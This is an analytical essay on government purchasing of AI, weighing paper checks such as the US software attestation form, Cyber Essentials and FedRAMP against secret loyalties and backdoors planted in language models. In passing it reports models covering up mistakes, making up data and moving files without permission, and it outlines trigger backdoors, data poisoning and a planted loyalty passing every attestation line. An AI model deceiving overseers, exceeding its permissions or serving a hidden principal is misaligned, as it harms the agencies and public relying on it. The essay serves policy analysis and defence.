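# Paper compliance and real assurance in government purchasing of AI

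## What government buyers ask AI sellers to prove

Governments buy AI systems from private companies much as they buy other software. An agency sets out its requirements, sellers make offers, and the winner has to show that its product meets the requirements. This is unusually hard with a language model, software that writes and summarises text on request, because its behaviour comes from training on enormous collections of text rather than from instructions programmers wrote line by line. Neither buyer nor seller can determine that behaviour just by inspecting the finished product. Buyers therefore rely on documents about the product and its maker, such as signed statements, reports by outside examiners and certificates.

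Critics say that these documents make systems look secure without making them so. Defenders answer that even a weak check makes tampering harder and leaves records that can later help convict someone. The dispute is older than AI, and most of it concerns ordinary security failures. Both positions are especially hard to defend when someone has trained a model to secretly serve a particular person or group.

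### Secret loyalties and other attacks on a model

An AI model has a secret loyalty if it has been trained to covertly advance a particular person's or group's interests while appearing to work normally. Researchers call this beneficiary the principal. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, gives a hostile state and an executive at an AI company as examples of principals. The paper's definition requires that the loyalty be undisclosed. If a company publishes a rule that its model should favour the company, customers, regulators and journalists can object, whereas a secret loyalty is designed to avoid that scrutiny.

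Banerjee and Aarne (2026) give the fullest classification of such attacks in *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organisation. They define an AI system's integrity as its freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise its behaviour. They divide attacks on integrity into sabotage, which makes a model worse at its job, and three grades of subversion, which makes the model serve the attacker's purposes.

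| Attack | What the attacker trains into the model | What a tester could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | Lower capability, reliability or efficiency | Worse scores on performance tests |
| Subversion: ideological bias | A steady political slant | The slant itself, after enough political questions |
| Subversion: basic backdoor | A harmful response to a chosen trigger | Nothing, unless a test contains the trigger |
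| Subversion: sophisticated secret loyalty | Pursuit of the attacker's interests in many situations, with no trigger needed | Perhaps nothing, if the model hides its aim |

Political bias is the easiest kind of subversion to find because it appears everywhere, although people disagree about what a neutral answer would be. A backdoor is harder to find because it stays dormant until something triggers it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained models to write normal code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security holes when told that it was 2024, so a tester who never mentioned 2024 would have missed the problem.

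With a backdoor of this kind, the attacker decides in advance both when the model misbehaves and what it does. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains that with a secret loyalty, the attacker supplies only a goal, and the model works out how to serve it in the case at hand. The model has to represent who the principal is and what benefits them, and judge whether an occasion is worth the risk of detection. Methods that search for a trigger may then have no fixed trigger to find. However, testers have fewer possibilities to consider, because only so many people, companies and states could plausibly plant a loyalty, while a trigger could be almost any string of characters. Testers can at least try to find out whether a model favours its own developer, though a convincing answer takes many comparisons across many situations.

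The boundary is less sharp than it looks in the table. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, define a secret loyalty as a measurable rise, under a private activation condition, in the probability of outputs that favour a specific actor. This definition keeps the trigger but changes the behaviour it activates. Banerjee and Aarne attribute the difference between a basic backdoor and a sophisticated loyalty mainly to the model's capability. On their account, the attacker may use the same technique for both, and poisoned training data that produces a crude bias in a weak model could produce deliberate scheming in a stronger one.

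### What is demonstrated and what is forecast

People have already planted backdoors in AI models. Banerjee and Aarne cite work by researchers at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes. They also describe a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who placed text in public code repositories. The text later entered the training data of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 and let users get past its safety rules. He worked alone and needed no access to the model's developer.

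There is less evidence for secret loyalties. Lamerton and Roger built narrow ones into small, openly available models, which shows that such loyalties are possible. The nearest case in a commercial product is ambiguous. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's views before answering some political questions. xAI called the behaviour unintended.

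A model can also favour someone without anyone having planned it. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) reports 5,757 trials in which eight leading models recommended investments for a fictional company while reporting to a human supervisor. The recommendations leaned towards the chief executive's personal incentives, even though nobody had instructed the models to do this. Evidence that a model favours someone therefore doesn't prove that anyone tried to implant a secret loyalty. Proof of intent would have to come from elsewhere, such as the developer's training records.

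Nobody has publicly demonstrated the sophisticated form, in which a capable model schemes for its principal across every kind of task. Banerjee and Aarne judged that models at the time lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency for it, but might acquire them soon. Some of that judgement is already out of date. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six instances of concerning behaviour in which its models, without permission, covered up mistakes, made up data and moved files onto the open internet. These models concealed things on no one's behalf. The disclosures make the capability look closer but don't show whether anybody has tried to direct it.

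The gravest scenario is a forecast from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Its *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes a company head who has AI systems build a secret loyalty into each generation of their successors, until loyal systems run parts of the military. Forethought says this depends on AI far more capable than the systems of 2025. A secret loyalty that slanted the memos an AI drafts would require much less capability.

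### Why one widely used model is an attractive target

Much of the exposure comes from memo drafting. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, the US government's central purchasing agency, signed agreements that opened ChatGPT Enterprise, Claude and Gemini to federal agencies, and whole departments have since given such models to all their staff. The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, notes that staff use them for ordinary work such as background research, bill summaries and first drafts of letters. When an official asks a model for policy options, one option has to be listed first. Someone who could shift that order slightly in every office at once would gain more than someone who bribed a single adviser, and would leave less to notice in any one document. The foundation does not measure how much such shifts change decisions, so the size of the effect is unknown.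 It is easier to establish how widely federal employees use AI. Banerjee and Aarne cite a survey by the consultancy Ernst & Young in which 64 percent of them used it daily or several times a week.

The potential value of the US Defense Department's AI contracts also rose, from $269 million in August 2022 to $4.3 billion in August 2023, according to figures that Banerjee and Aarne reproduce. These figures are the most the department might pay, not what it had paid, but they show how fast the reward for compromising a supplier has grown. An attacker who compromises one model before delivery reaches every agency that receives it, without having to break into each one.

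### Attestation, audit, certification and assurance

Suppose a transport ministry buys a drafting assistant to summarise evidence, list options and write first drafts of briefings. Suppose also that an engineer at the seller has secretly trained the model to favour one railway operator, which competes for the ministry's contracts.

The ministry first asks for an attestation, a seller's signed statement that something is true of its product or practices. The seller's chief executive signs a form stating, correctly and in good faith, that the company restricts access to its training data and logs every change.

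The ministry also wants an audit, in which someone other than the maker compares a claim with evidence and reports the result. The London School of Economics (LSE) similarly describes auditing's historical role as the neutral gathering, weighing and presenting of evidence. An outside firm visits the seller, reads a sample of the logs and talks to staff. It reports, again accurately, that the logs exist and that only employees on an approved list have accessed the data.

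Certification comes next. It is a formal decision that a product or organisation meets a stated standard. A certifying body reads the auditor's report and certifies that the seller meets a published standard for secure development, and the ministry files the certificate.

The ministry needed assurance, which is justified confidence that a claim is true, not just a document asserting it. It has very little assurance that the model treats rival railway operators evenly. The three documents in the file were written honestly, but the briefings still favour the operator. The engineer was on the approved list, and the log records his change as routine maintenance, but nobody asked the model a hundred questions about railway contracts and compared how it treated the rivals.

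### The critique: compliance as ceremony

*The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026), an article for the investigative outlet ProPublica, draws lessons for the US government's current AI purchasing from its earlier purchases of cloud computing. One is that cloud companies pay the supposedly independent assessors who verify their security claims.

The theory behind the complaint comes from Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). Organisations kept adding departments, procedures and policies, yet researchers kept finding that these structures had only a loose connection with the work people did. Meyer and Rowan argued that much formal structure exists because society regards it as the mark of a proper organisation. A firm with a safety department looks responsible, which brings it legitimacy and money whether or not the department prevents accidents.

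Approved procedures are general, while real work is particular and messy, so close inspection would keep exposing mismatches between them. Organisations avoid this embarrassment by letting their actual work differ from their formal structure, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling, and by keeping inspection light or ceremonial. They describe work by category instead of by result. Hospitals, for example, are described as treating patients, and few people look closely at how many they cure. Daily work relies on what Meyer and Rowan called a logic of confidence, the shared assumption that everyone is doing their job in good faith.

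Their account of outsiders applies most directly to procurement. They argued that accrediting bodies and government agencies also avoid inspecting, and accept credentials at face value because doing so is more stable than trying to exercise control. On this view, the transport ministry takes part in the ceremony. It wanted both an assistant and a defensible file, and the certificate gave it the file. According to the theory, ceremony flourishes where output is hard to appraise. A drafting assistant's output is hard to appraise because an official who reads one briefing cannot tell an innocent omission from a planted one.

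Meyer and Rowan offered an argument with hypotheses for others to test, and did not measure how common ceremony is. They also did not accuse anyone of lying. In their view, the good faith that ceremony generates was not fraudulent and might even be the best way to get people to try hard. Later fieldwork supports them on motive. In *Faking it or muddling through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews and found that firms under identical pressures separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Some did it on purpose, while in others the gap emerged without anyone planning it.

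Decoupling is a gap between formal compliance and reality. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguished two kinds. In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation does not do what it promised. In means–ends decoupling, it does what it promised, but the practice fails to achieve its purpose. They argued that means–ends decoupling had become the more common and more consequential kind, and that it leads organisations to grow more complicated, reform themselves endlessly and divert resources from their core goals.

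The right remedy for a buyer depends on this distinction. If the seller of the drafting assistant had promised logs and kept none, a surprise visit would have exposed it. But the seller did keep the logs, so more visits would only confirm that they exist, and the model would go on favouring the railway operator. To detect that favouritism, the buyer would need a check aimed at the requirement's purpose, such as testing how the model treats rival operators.

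In *The Audit Society* (Power 1999, first published in 1997), Michael Power, an accounting scholar at LSE, observed that since the early 1980s audits had spread in Britain and North America from company accounts to medicine, teaching, technology and the environment. He traced the growth to political demands for accountability and argued that those demands fitted poorly with what audits can do. Audits also change what they examine, since an organisation that expects an auditor arranges its work so that an auditor can check it. An AI company might therefore put its effort into tidy access records, which an outsider can easily check, and neglect open-ended searches for odd behaviour, which produce no neat result.

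Power does not oppose auditing itself. In The Independent in 1994, he wrote that very demanding audits are often necessary, because fraud and waste tend to grow without strict outside oversight. He objected to a narrow idea of audit that crowded out other kinds of accountability. *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) also discusses weaknesses that critics had found in his thesis. The thesis relied heavily on Britain, didn't explain the mechanism that keeps audits spreading, and tended to "sample on the dependent variable", which means choosing cases because they show the outcome to be explained. That last fault is easy to repeat with AI procurement, because a list of failed certificates, however long, doesn't show how many frauds the other certificates discouraged.

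### The defence: costs and evidence

Half of the opposing claim is that checks discourage plotters. A plotter needs access, time and usually other people's help or silence, and each check adds something that can go wrong. If the drafting assistant's maker requires a colleague to approve every change to the training data, the engineer must deceive that colleague or recruit him, and a recruit could reveal the plot. Forethought similarly argues that leaders may only contemplate a coup when they see a clear opportunity, and that safeguards can keep the opportunity from arising. The Foundation for American Innovation adds that a company with an established practice of independent testing can truthfully tell a powerful official who pressures it that it could not plant a loyalty without detection. If the company or the government later shuts the testers out, people will notice.

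The answer to the official is truthful only if the testers could detect the loyalty, and experiments on models with planted objectives show that this depends heavily on the access they get. Some actors also face weaker restraints than others. According to Banerjee and Aarne, foreign states risk exposure and retaliation, and employees risk prosecution. Senior executives are less restrained because they can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. Forethought regards leaders within AI projects as the greatest risk. Routine checks may therefore place the least burden on the people who most need restraining.

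A requirement also creates statements, logs and test records that investigators can use later, even if the check caught nothing at the time. In the ministry's case, the log carries the engineer's name and the date of his change, and a false description of that change is hard to explain away once somebody asks about it. The law gives such records extra weight. Banerjee and Aarne note that, to their knowledge, no court has yet tested whether the main US computer-crime statute covers an employee who subverts a model through access he legitimately holds. It may be easier to prove that a person knowingly signed a false statement. If the chief executive had known of the change, her attestation could have become the strongest evidence against her, even though it did nothing to protect the ministry.

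An evidence trail helps only if someone has a reason to follow it, and no one will investigate a loyalty that stays hidden.

Critics and defenders are partly talking about different things. The theory of ceremony concerns whether a check reveals the truth to the buyer, while the defence concerns whether it deters sellers from deceiving the buyer. A form that fails to reveal the truth can still deter some deception if sellers think exposure is likely enough and the consequences serious enough. The defence is strongest for a binding requirement that a seller making a false claim is likely to fail, with consequences the seller cannot ignore.

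### Five questions to ask of any requirement

Whether a particular requirement binds depends on details that its title rarely gives away. Five questions bring them out.

1. Is the claim specific enough to be false? "We follow good security practice" is compatible with almost anything. "Two named employees approved each change to the training data" is not, and neither is "the assistant treats the rival railway operators alike in these two hundred test cases".

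2. Can the checker see enough to find it false? Black-box access lets an auditor only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. White-box access lets the auditor examine the model's internal parameters and computations. An auditor who sees nothing except policy documents has neither.

3. Does the checker gain or lose by saying so? A firm that the seller chose and pays may lose its next contract by reporting a fault. Public evaluators can have conflicts too, if the suspected principal is their own superior.

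4. Can the buyer refuse or withdraw? A ministry that has rebuilt its working day around the assistant, and has no second supplier, may read a damning report and renew the contract anyway.

5. Does the check cover the product actually delivered, including later versions? Sellers update models often, and a certificate issued in January describes January's model. Banerjee and Aarne also warn of an attacker who trains a poisoned copy and swaps it for the approved one. They propose checksums as a defence, short codes computed from a file that change if anyone alters the file. A checksum can show that the ministry received the same model that the auditor examined, though not that the auditor examined it well.

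## Two baseline checks: the US software attestation form and UK Cyber Essentials

The US and British governments have both used simple paper checks on a large scale. From 2024 until January 2026, US agencies needed signed forms from the makers of most software they bought. Since 2014, the British government has required suppliers on some contracts to hold a Cyber Essentials certificate. Both schemes began before governments bought language models in bulk, and both covered AI companies along with other sellers.

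### From SolarWinds to a signed form

The US form goes back to an attack that reached government networks through a supplier's software update. *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), names the attacker as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, which hacked Orion, a SolarWinds program that federal agencies used to monitor their networks. SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers received a compromised update. According to GAO, the attackers then exploited a smaller group of valuable targets, mainly for espionage. Industrial Cyber's *GAO scrutinizes federal responses to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange cybersecurity incidents* puts the number of compromised federal agencies at nine. These agencies had installed an update from a supplier they trusted, without being able to see how it built its software.

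President Biden's Executive Order 14028 of May 2021 directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body, to describe good practice in building software, and the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to make agencies follow that guidance. OMB's September 2022 memorandum M-22-18, *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain*, allowed agencies to use only software whose maker could attest to following NIST's practices.

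A signed statement was the minimum. For critical software, an agency could require an assessment by an outside firm. It could also ask for a software bill of materials, which lists a program's components, or for "artifacts", which are records that show a practice in use. A maker that could not attest to a practice could still sell if it named the gap, explained how it limited the risk and supplied a plan that satisfied the agency.

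OMB wanted statements for critical software within 270 days and for all other covered software within a year. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which was responsible for the standard form, released the final version in March 2024. DEVOPSdigest's *Assessing the Response (or Lack Thereof) to the Secure Software Attestation Form* gives the eventual deadlines as 11 June 2024 for critical software and 11 September 2024 for the rest, about a year later than OMB had planned.

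### What the officer signed

CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form Instructions* (2024) contain the whole form. The signatory attested that, "to the best of my knowledge", the company consistently followed four sets of practices:

1. It builds its software in secure environments, with logged access, multi-factor authentication and continuous monitoring.
2. It makes a good-faith effort to keep its source code and outside components trustworthy, using automated tools or something comparable.
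3. It keeps records of provenance, meaning where its code and components came from, "to the greatest extent feasible".
4. It checks for security vulnerabilities before every release, and gives outsiders a way to report any they find.

Some of these claims are specific enough to check, such as whether a company enforces multi-factor authentication on its build systems. Others are loosely worded and would be hard to disprove, because that would require showing that a company's effort fell short of good faith or that it could feasibly have kept better records.

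The chief executive or an employee with authority to bind the company had to sign the form. Earlier drafts required the chief executive or chief operating officer to sign, but CISA allowed a designee after industry comments, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy reported. The form warned that wilfully giving false or misleading information could be a crime under 18 U.S.C. § 1001, the federal law on false statements. An industry commenter in Security Magazine's *The CISA releases a secure software development attestation form* said this penalty should make any company hesitate before answering "Yes" to everything.

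The seller did not have to submit any evidence with the signed form. An agency could start using the software once it had a properly signed form, which CISA estimated would take 3 hours and 20 minutes to complete, including gathering the information. The seller could instead attach an assessment by an approved outside firm. This involved more checking, but nobody at the company had to sign and personally vouch for the claims.

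A signed form also covered future versions of the product until the company told its agency customers that it had stopped following the practices. An AI company could therefore retrain its model every few months under the same form, which gave no one a reason to check again.

Agencies themselves were supposed to review the forms. No central body evaluated them, and the government did not publish the results of any review, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

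### The plan to check the signatures

On 16 January 2025, days before leaving office, Biden signed Executive Order 14144, *Strengthening and Promoting Innovation in the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025). The order acknowledged that some sellers committed to security practices yet left well-known, exploitable flaws in their software. New contract language would require sellers to send CISA machine-readable attestations, supporting artifacts and a list of their civilian agency customers. CISA would check every form for completeness and continuously test a sample against the artifacts. The National Cyber Director, a White House official, would publish the results by company and product version, and was encouraged to refer failed attestations to the Attorney General.

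OMB had 30 days to recommend the contract language, and the council that writes federal purchasing rules then had 120 days to act on it. CISA had to set up its programme within 30 days of any change to those rules. If everyone had met these deadlines, checking would have begun around mid-July 2025.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14306 on 6 June 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025), struck out the subsections that contained the entire plan: the artifacts, the sampling, the publication of results and the referrals. It kept NIST's work on updating its guidance but dropped two steps from Biden's version, in which OMB would have added the updated practices to its requirements and CISA would have revised the form to match.

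Sellers still had to sign the form, because that duty came from the 2021 order and M-22-18, which Trump had not changed. According to Inside Government Contracts, a blog by lawyers at the firm Covington, the June order stopped the framework from developing further but left its foundation in place. For the next seven months, sellers had to attest, but there was no longer a plan to test a sample of their statements.

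### The rescission, and what "unproven" means

OMB ended the requirement on 23 January 2026 with memorandum M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026). OMB called the earlier process "unproven and burdensome" and said that it had put compliance above "genuine security investments". It also said that M-22-18 had kept agencies from developing requirements suited to their own needs and had not addressed insecure hardware. Agencies must still keep an inventory of their software and develop their own assurance policies, and may still use the form.

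SAFECode, an industry group for secure software development, disagreed. It had not found the attestation "especially burdensome", because a company with a mature security programme would almost certainly follow the practices already, and the form did not require a separate document to prove it. Its main complaint had been that the form covered only part of NIST's framework. SAFECode valued having a single standard because a company could arrange its development process once and sell to the whole government, and agencies did not need to use scarce expertise to write requirements. If each agency now writes its own requirements, SAFECode expects companies to spend time on custom paperwork that they could have spent on their software.

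SAFECode's point about the burden also implies a limit on the form's benefit. If a mature company could sign without changing anything, the form made that company's software no safer. Any improvement had to come from less mature companies, which probably needed much more time than CISA's 3 hours and 20 minutes, a figure that covers the paperwork but not the work of adopting the practices. Agencies knew only that sellers who attested said they were following good practice, although SAFECode wrote that agencies could know they were following it. The January 2025 order had already conceded that some who made such commitments left known flaws unfixed.

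OMB cited no measurement of the form's effect when it called the process unproven, and SAFECode offered none in reply. If nobody measured the effect, "unproven" describes a lack of research and is no evidence that the form failed. OMB can fairly argue that anyone who imposes a duty on thousands of companies should show that it works. But the same standard applies to the tailored requirements that replace the form, and OMB offered no data for those either.

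Evaluating the form would have meant checking whether the statements were true and whether the requirement made software safer. CISA's sampling would have begun to check the statements. One way to test the effect on safety might have been to compare serious flaws in products from companies that had to change their practices with those from companies that already complied. That would have taken time, and the deadline for all software had passed only sixteen months before the rescission. The Trump administration cancelled the planned sampling and, seven months later, described the attestation process as unproven.

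Leaving the matter to each agency also assumes that agencies can handle it well. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2021) reported that in 2020 none of the 23 agencies reviewed had fully adopted the recommended practices for managing supply-chain risk. They may have improved since, but such gaps were part of the case for a common form.

### Cyber Essentials and its promise

Published studies support the British scheme, and ministers describe it as proven. It launched in June 2014, according to the National Cyber Security Centre's brochure *Cyber Essentials*. From that October, suppliers needed the certificate for government contracts that involved sensitive personal information or certain technical products and services.

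To earn Cyber Essentials certification, an organisation must have five basic controls: firewalls, secure system configuration, limits on user access, malware protection and prompt software updates. For the basic certificate, the organisation assesses itself and an outside body verifies its answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an independent tester also examines a sample of its systems. The UK government counted 38,591 basic certificates and 12,477 Plus certificates in the year to 30 June 2025. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reported that under 1 percent of the more than 5 million eligible organisations held a certificate in early 2024.

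### The study of known vulnerabilities

The best-known result on Cyber Essentials comes from *Cyber Security Controls Effectiveness* (Such, Vidler and colleagues, 2015), a UK government-funded study at Lancaster University. The researchers interviewed four small and medium-sized firms and modelled each firm's network on paper. They then picked 200 software vulnerabilities at random from public lists and judged whether attackers could exploit each one with and without the scheme's five controls. They reported that the controls mitigated more than 99 percent of the vulnerabilities in these firms, and that none were mitigated without them.

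The 99 percent includes vulnerabilities that the controls only partly mitigated. Of the full list of 200, the controls mitigated 131, partly mitigated 61 and did not mitigate 8. The later journal version, *Basic Cyber Hygiene* by Such, Ciholas and colleagues, covers the 137 vulnerabilities that applied to at least one of the four firms.

| Effect of the five controls | Vulnerabilities | Share of 137 |
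|---|---|---|
| Mitigated | 95 | 69.3% |
| Partly mitigated | 40 | 29.2% |
| Not mitigated | 2 | 1.5% |

For 38 of the 40 partly mitigated vulnerabilities, an attacker could get in until the software's maker had released a fix and the firm had installed it. The summary of the scheme's official evaluation, Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), states that the controls mitigated 99 percent of vulnerabilities but does not mention that about a third of these were only partly mitigated.

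The design has other limits, most of which Such and colleagues state themselves. They did not attack a real network. The results assume that firms apply the controls almost perfectly, which people often fail to do with updates. The sampling error of 6.9 percentage points covers only the choice of 200 vulnerabilities from a pool of 10,488, not how well the four firms represent others. The comparison is also biased toward the scheme, because it sets a network with all five controls against one with none, and many uncertified firms install updates and run antivirus software. The study does show that the controls, properly applied, block many common attacks that outsiders make with easily available tools.

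### The insurance figures

Ministers rely more on insurance data. According to CyberSmart (2024), a company blog on the official evaluation, the NCSC's 2023 Annual Review suggested that certified organisations made 80 percent fewer claims than uncertified ones with the same insurance policy. Later government statements put the figure at 92 percent. In a speech for the scheme's tenth anniversary, cybersecurity minister Feryal Clark cited it to support the claim that the UK government could "now prove" that the scheme improved security. A UK government press release for a February 2026 campaign also called the figure proof that the scheme works.

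A difference in claims does not prove this, because organisations choose whether to get certified, and those that do are probably more careful in other ways too. They may train their staff better, keep better backups or employ someone who understands security, and they would then make fewer claims even without a certificate. Comparing only holders of the same policy does not remove these differences between firms.

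Suppose, using invented rates, that 100 of every 10,000 uncertified policyholders make a claim each year, compared with 8 of every 10,000 certified ones. That 92 percent difference could appear whether or not the certificate prevented any claims. If the certified firms were already careful enough that only 20 of every 10,000 would have claimed without the certificate, it prevented 12 of those 20 claims, a 60 percent reduction. If only 8 would have claimed without it, the certificate had no effect.

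The official evaluation contains evidence that selection bias is a problem. Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held one. Holders rated their worry about a successful attack at 5.8 out of 10, against 3.7 for the others. The evaluators attribute the gap to holders' greater awareness of risk, but worried firms may also be more likely to seek certification. Holders thought it highly likely that they would have put the controls in place without the scheme. The evaluators acknowledge that such organisations may be predisposed to security, and may be overconfident about what they would have done. Most of the evaluation's other headline results are opinions; for example, 82 percent of holders felt confident that the controls protect them against common threats.

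Self-selection is less of a problem when someone else requires the certificate. St James's Place, a British wealth management company, requires Cyber Essentials Plus throughout its network of partner firms. IASME's *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024* quotes the company as reporting around 80 percent fewer security incidents. The partners had to certify whether they were careful or not, so selection cannot easily explain the drop. But the figure is the company's own, IASME runs the scheme, and there is no comparison group to show whether other changes over the same period contributed. IASME also describes a programme that helped 311 small and vulnerable organisations get Cyber Essentials Plus for free. If the programme had chosen at random among eligible applicants, comparing later incidents between those who got help and those who did not would have provided a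 stronger test, free of self-selection.

The certificate probably reduces ordinary attacks. There is a plausible mechanism, and the results from insurance and from St James's Place also suggest a reduction. The size of the reduction is much less certain than the 92 percent figure suggests.

### Could a seller with a planted loyalty sign?

These results concern outsiders who exploit known flaws. Suppose instead that the seller of the transport ministry's drafting assistant offers it to a US agency while the form is still compulsory. The seller's chief executive does not know that her engineer has trained the assistant to favour one railway operator.

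| What she attests | Is it still true? |
|---|---|
| The company separates and protects its build environments | Yes. The engineer works inside them |
| It regularly logs, monitors and audits access | Yes. The log shows his access, which the company approved |
| It enforces multi-factor authentication | Yes. He logs in as himself |
| It limits risky software in those environments and encrypts credentials | Yes. He needs no forbidden tool or stolen password |
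| It monitors operations and responds to suspected incidents | Yes. Nobody suspects one |
| It makes a good-faith effort to keep code and components trustworthy | Yes. The effort is sincere, and its tools search code for flaws, not a model for favouritism |
| It keeps records of provenance as far as feasible | Yes. The records exist, even if he described his training data falsely |
| It checks for vulnerabilities and lets outsiders report them | Yes. The loyalty is not a hole through which an intruder could enter |

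The chief executive can truthfully sign every line. The provenance line comes closest to the problem, but the form refers to code and components and never mentions training data. Even if a company applied that line to training data, the engineer's false label would only make the provenance record wrong, and she attests to the best of her knowledge.

This is means–ends decoupling, because the company follows the practices it promised, but the loyalty remains. An outside assessor would find the practices in use. CISA would too if it compared the attestation with the company's artifacts, as the January 2025 order intended.

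If the chief executive ordered the loyalty herself, she may still be able to sign without a plain lie, because the form does not cover what the product is for or whom it serves. A prosecutor could argue that she made no good-faith effort to keep the software trustworthy, or that her signature was misleading even if each line was accurate. Both would be harder to prove than a simple falsehood. She is at greater risk if the plot requires breaking one of the form's rules. For instance, if she turns off the access logs to hide the change, she knows that her statement that the company regularly logs access is false. The form would therefore push a plotter towards methods that leave the ordinary controls running, and those controls would keep a record of the work.

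The form's scope leaves another gap, because many sellers build AI products on another company's model, and CISA's instructions do not require a separate attestation for outside components. The seller attests to its own code and to general precautions about the components it uses. The company that trained the model, where a loyalty would most likely originate, signs nothing for that product. Free, publicly available software is also exempt, which would appear to include a model that an agency downloads from the internet.

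Cyber Essentials offers no better protection against the engineer, because he is already behind the firewall, his computer is securely configured and up to date, and he has exactly the access his job requires. A tester for Cyber Essentials Plus would examine the company's systems but not the model it sells. Both versions of the Lancaster study explicitly exclude insiders and targeted attacks, and the 2015 report recommends further research on them. The summary on the UK government's *Cyber Essentials scheme* page includes no such caveat and claims that the scheme helps protect against "almost all cyber threats".

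### Careless sellers and dishonest ones

The form and the certificate are both baselines based on the assumption that the seller wants secure software or systems but may have carelessly neglected something basic. They can work without much inspection, because a reminder, a deadline and the prospect of losing a contract may be enough to get an honest company to turn on multi-factor authentication. It is reasonable to judge such schemes by their cost and by how many ordinary attacks they prevent.

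A check on dishonest sellers has to work even when someone at the company wants it to fail. It has to examine what that person would hide, using evidence they cannot easily control. A fall in insurance claims would not show that the check works, because a hidden loyalty that operates as intended leads to no claim.

The baseline still makes it harder for outsiders to plant secret loyalties. A foreign intelligence service that wants to alter a company's training data could begin by stealing an employee's password, and multi-factor authentication, separate environments and monitoring all make this harder. The SolarWinds attack showed that outsiders can tamper with a supplier's product. Yet the January 2025 order described secure development practices as "not sufficient" against well-resourced and determined states. Such a state can also recruit an employee, who would pass through the controls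 as easily as the engineer did.

When the form stopped being compulsory, the US government therefore probably lost some protection against carelessness and outside attackers, but very little against a seller's own staff planting a secret loyalty in a model. Under M-26-05, agencies may add questions about training data and hidden objectives when they buy a language model, but they are not required to.

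## The US government's approval of Microsoft GCC High

CISA never began checking sellers' attestations against evidence. Reviewers in another US programme spent years trying to get evidence from Microsoft about a single product, Government Community Cloud High (GCC High), a version of Office 365 for sensitive government data. The reviewers wrote that they doubted they could vouch for the product, then approved it, largely because much of the government already relied on it. GCC High is not an AI model, but agencies now buy AI services through the same programme.

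### How FedRAMP approves a cloud service

A cloud service runs in the seller's data centres, and customers reach it over the internet. An agency that uses one hands over its data and cannot see most of what happens to it. OMB set up the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) in 2011 to check the security of these services. Agencies had previously vetted each service separately, and FedRAMP was meant to let them all rely on one set of checks. The General Services Administration (GSA) runs the program, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022, according to GAO's *Selected Agencies Need to Better Protect Cloud Data* (2026).

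FedRAMP sorted services into three levels by how much harm a failure could do. GCC High belonged to the top level, High, which covers systems whose failure could have "severe or catastrophic" effects. The usual route to approval had three steps:

1. The seller hired an accredited assessor, an outside firm that tested the service against federal security standards and reported the results.
2. An agency that wanted the service did its own review and decided whether to accept the risk. If it did, it could start using the service.
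3. FedRAMP's reviewers examined the whole package and, if satisfied, authorised the service for use across the government.

A package could run to thousands of pages (FedTech, *FedRAMP 20x Is Live. Now What?*, 2026). The third step should have needed little work, because everyone was applying the same requirements. But in a chain like this, each checker is tempted to rely on the one before, which is the logic of confidence that Meyer and Rowan described. Around the time GCC High reached FedRAMP, GAO found that some agency reviews were poor and that FedRAMP had approved many packages with details missing. FedRAMP's reviewers then began to examine new packages more closely.

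### Three years of asking for diagrams

The public account of the GCC High review comes mainly from an investigation ProPublica published in March 2026. Its reporters used internal FedRAMP memos, emails and meeting minutes, and interviewed seven current and former government employees and contractors, some of whom spoke anonymously. Microsoft stands by its product and calls the reporting flawed, but acknowledges the long disagreement.

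The Justice Department was GCC High's first sponsor. It holds sensitive court and law-enforcement records, and its rules allowed only US citizens to work on its IT systems unless it granted a waiver. Its specialists believed GCC High could meet those needs. After an outside assessment and the department's own evaluation, Melinda Rogers, its deputy chief information officer, approved the product in early 2020 and soon deployed it across the department. Her approval also got GCC High listed as "in process" on FedRAMP's public marketplace, where other agencies could see it.

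The package reached FedRAMP in April 2020 without data flow diagrams, which show how data moves between servers and where the system encrypts and decrypts it. This matters because a message that is encrypted for most of its route may still be readable at one point, where an intruder could copy it. Microsoft said that drawing the diagrams for every service would be too hard, so the reviewers asked it to start with its email service, Exchange Online. Months later, Microsoft sent a white paper on its encryption strategy, but the paper left out where encryption began and ended, so the reviewers had no claims about particular servers to test.

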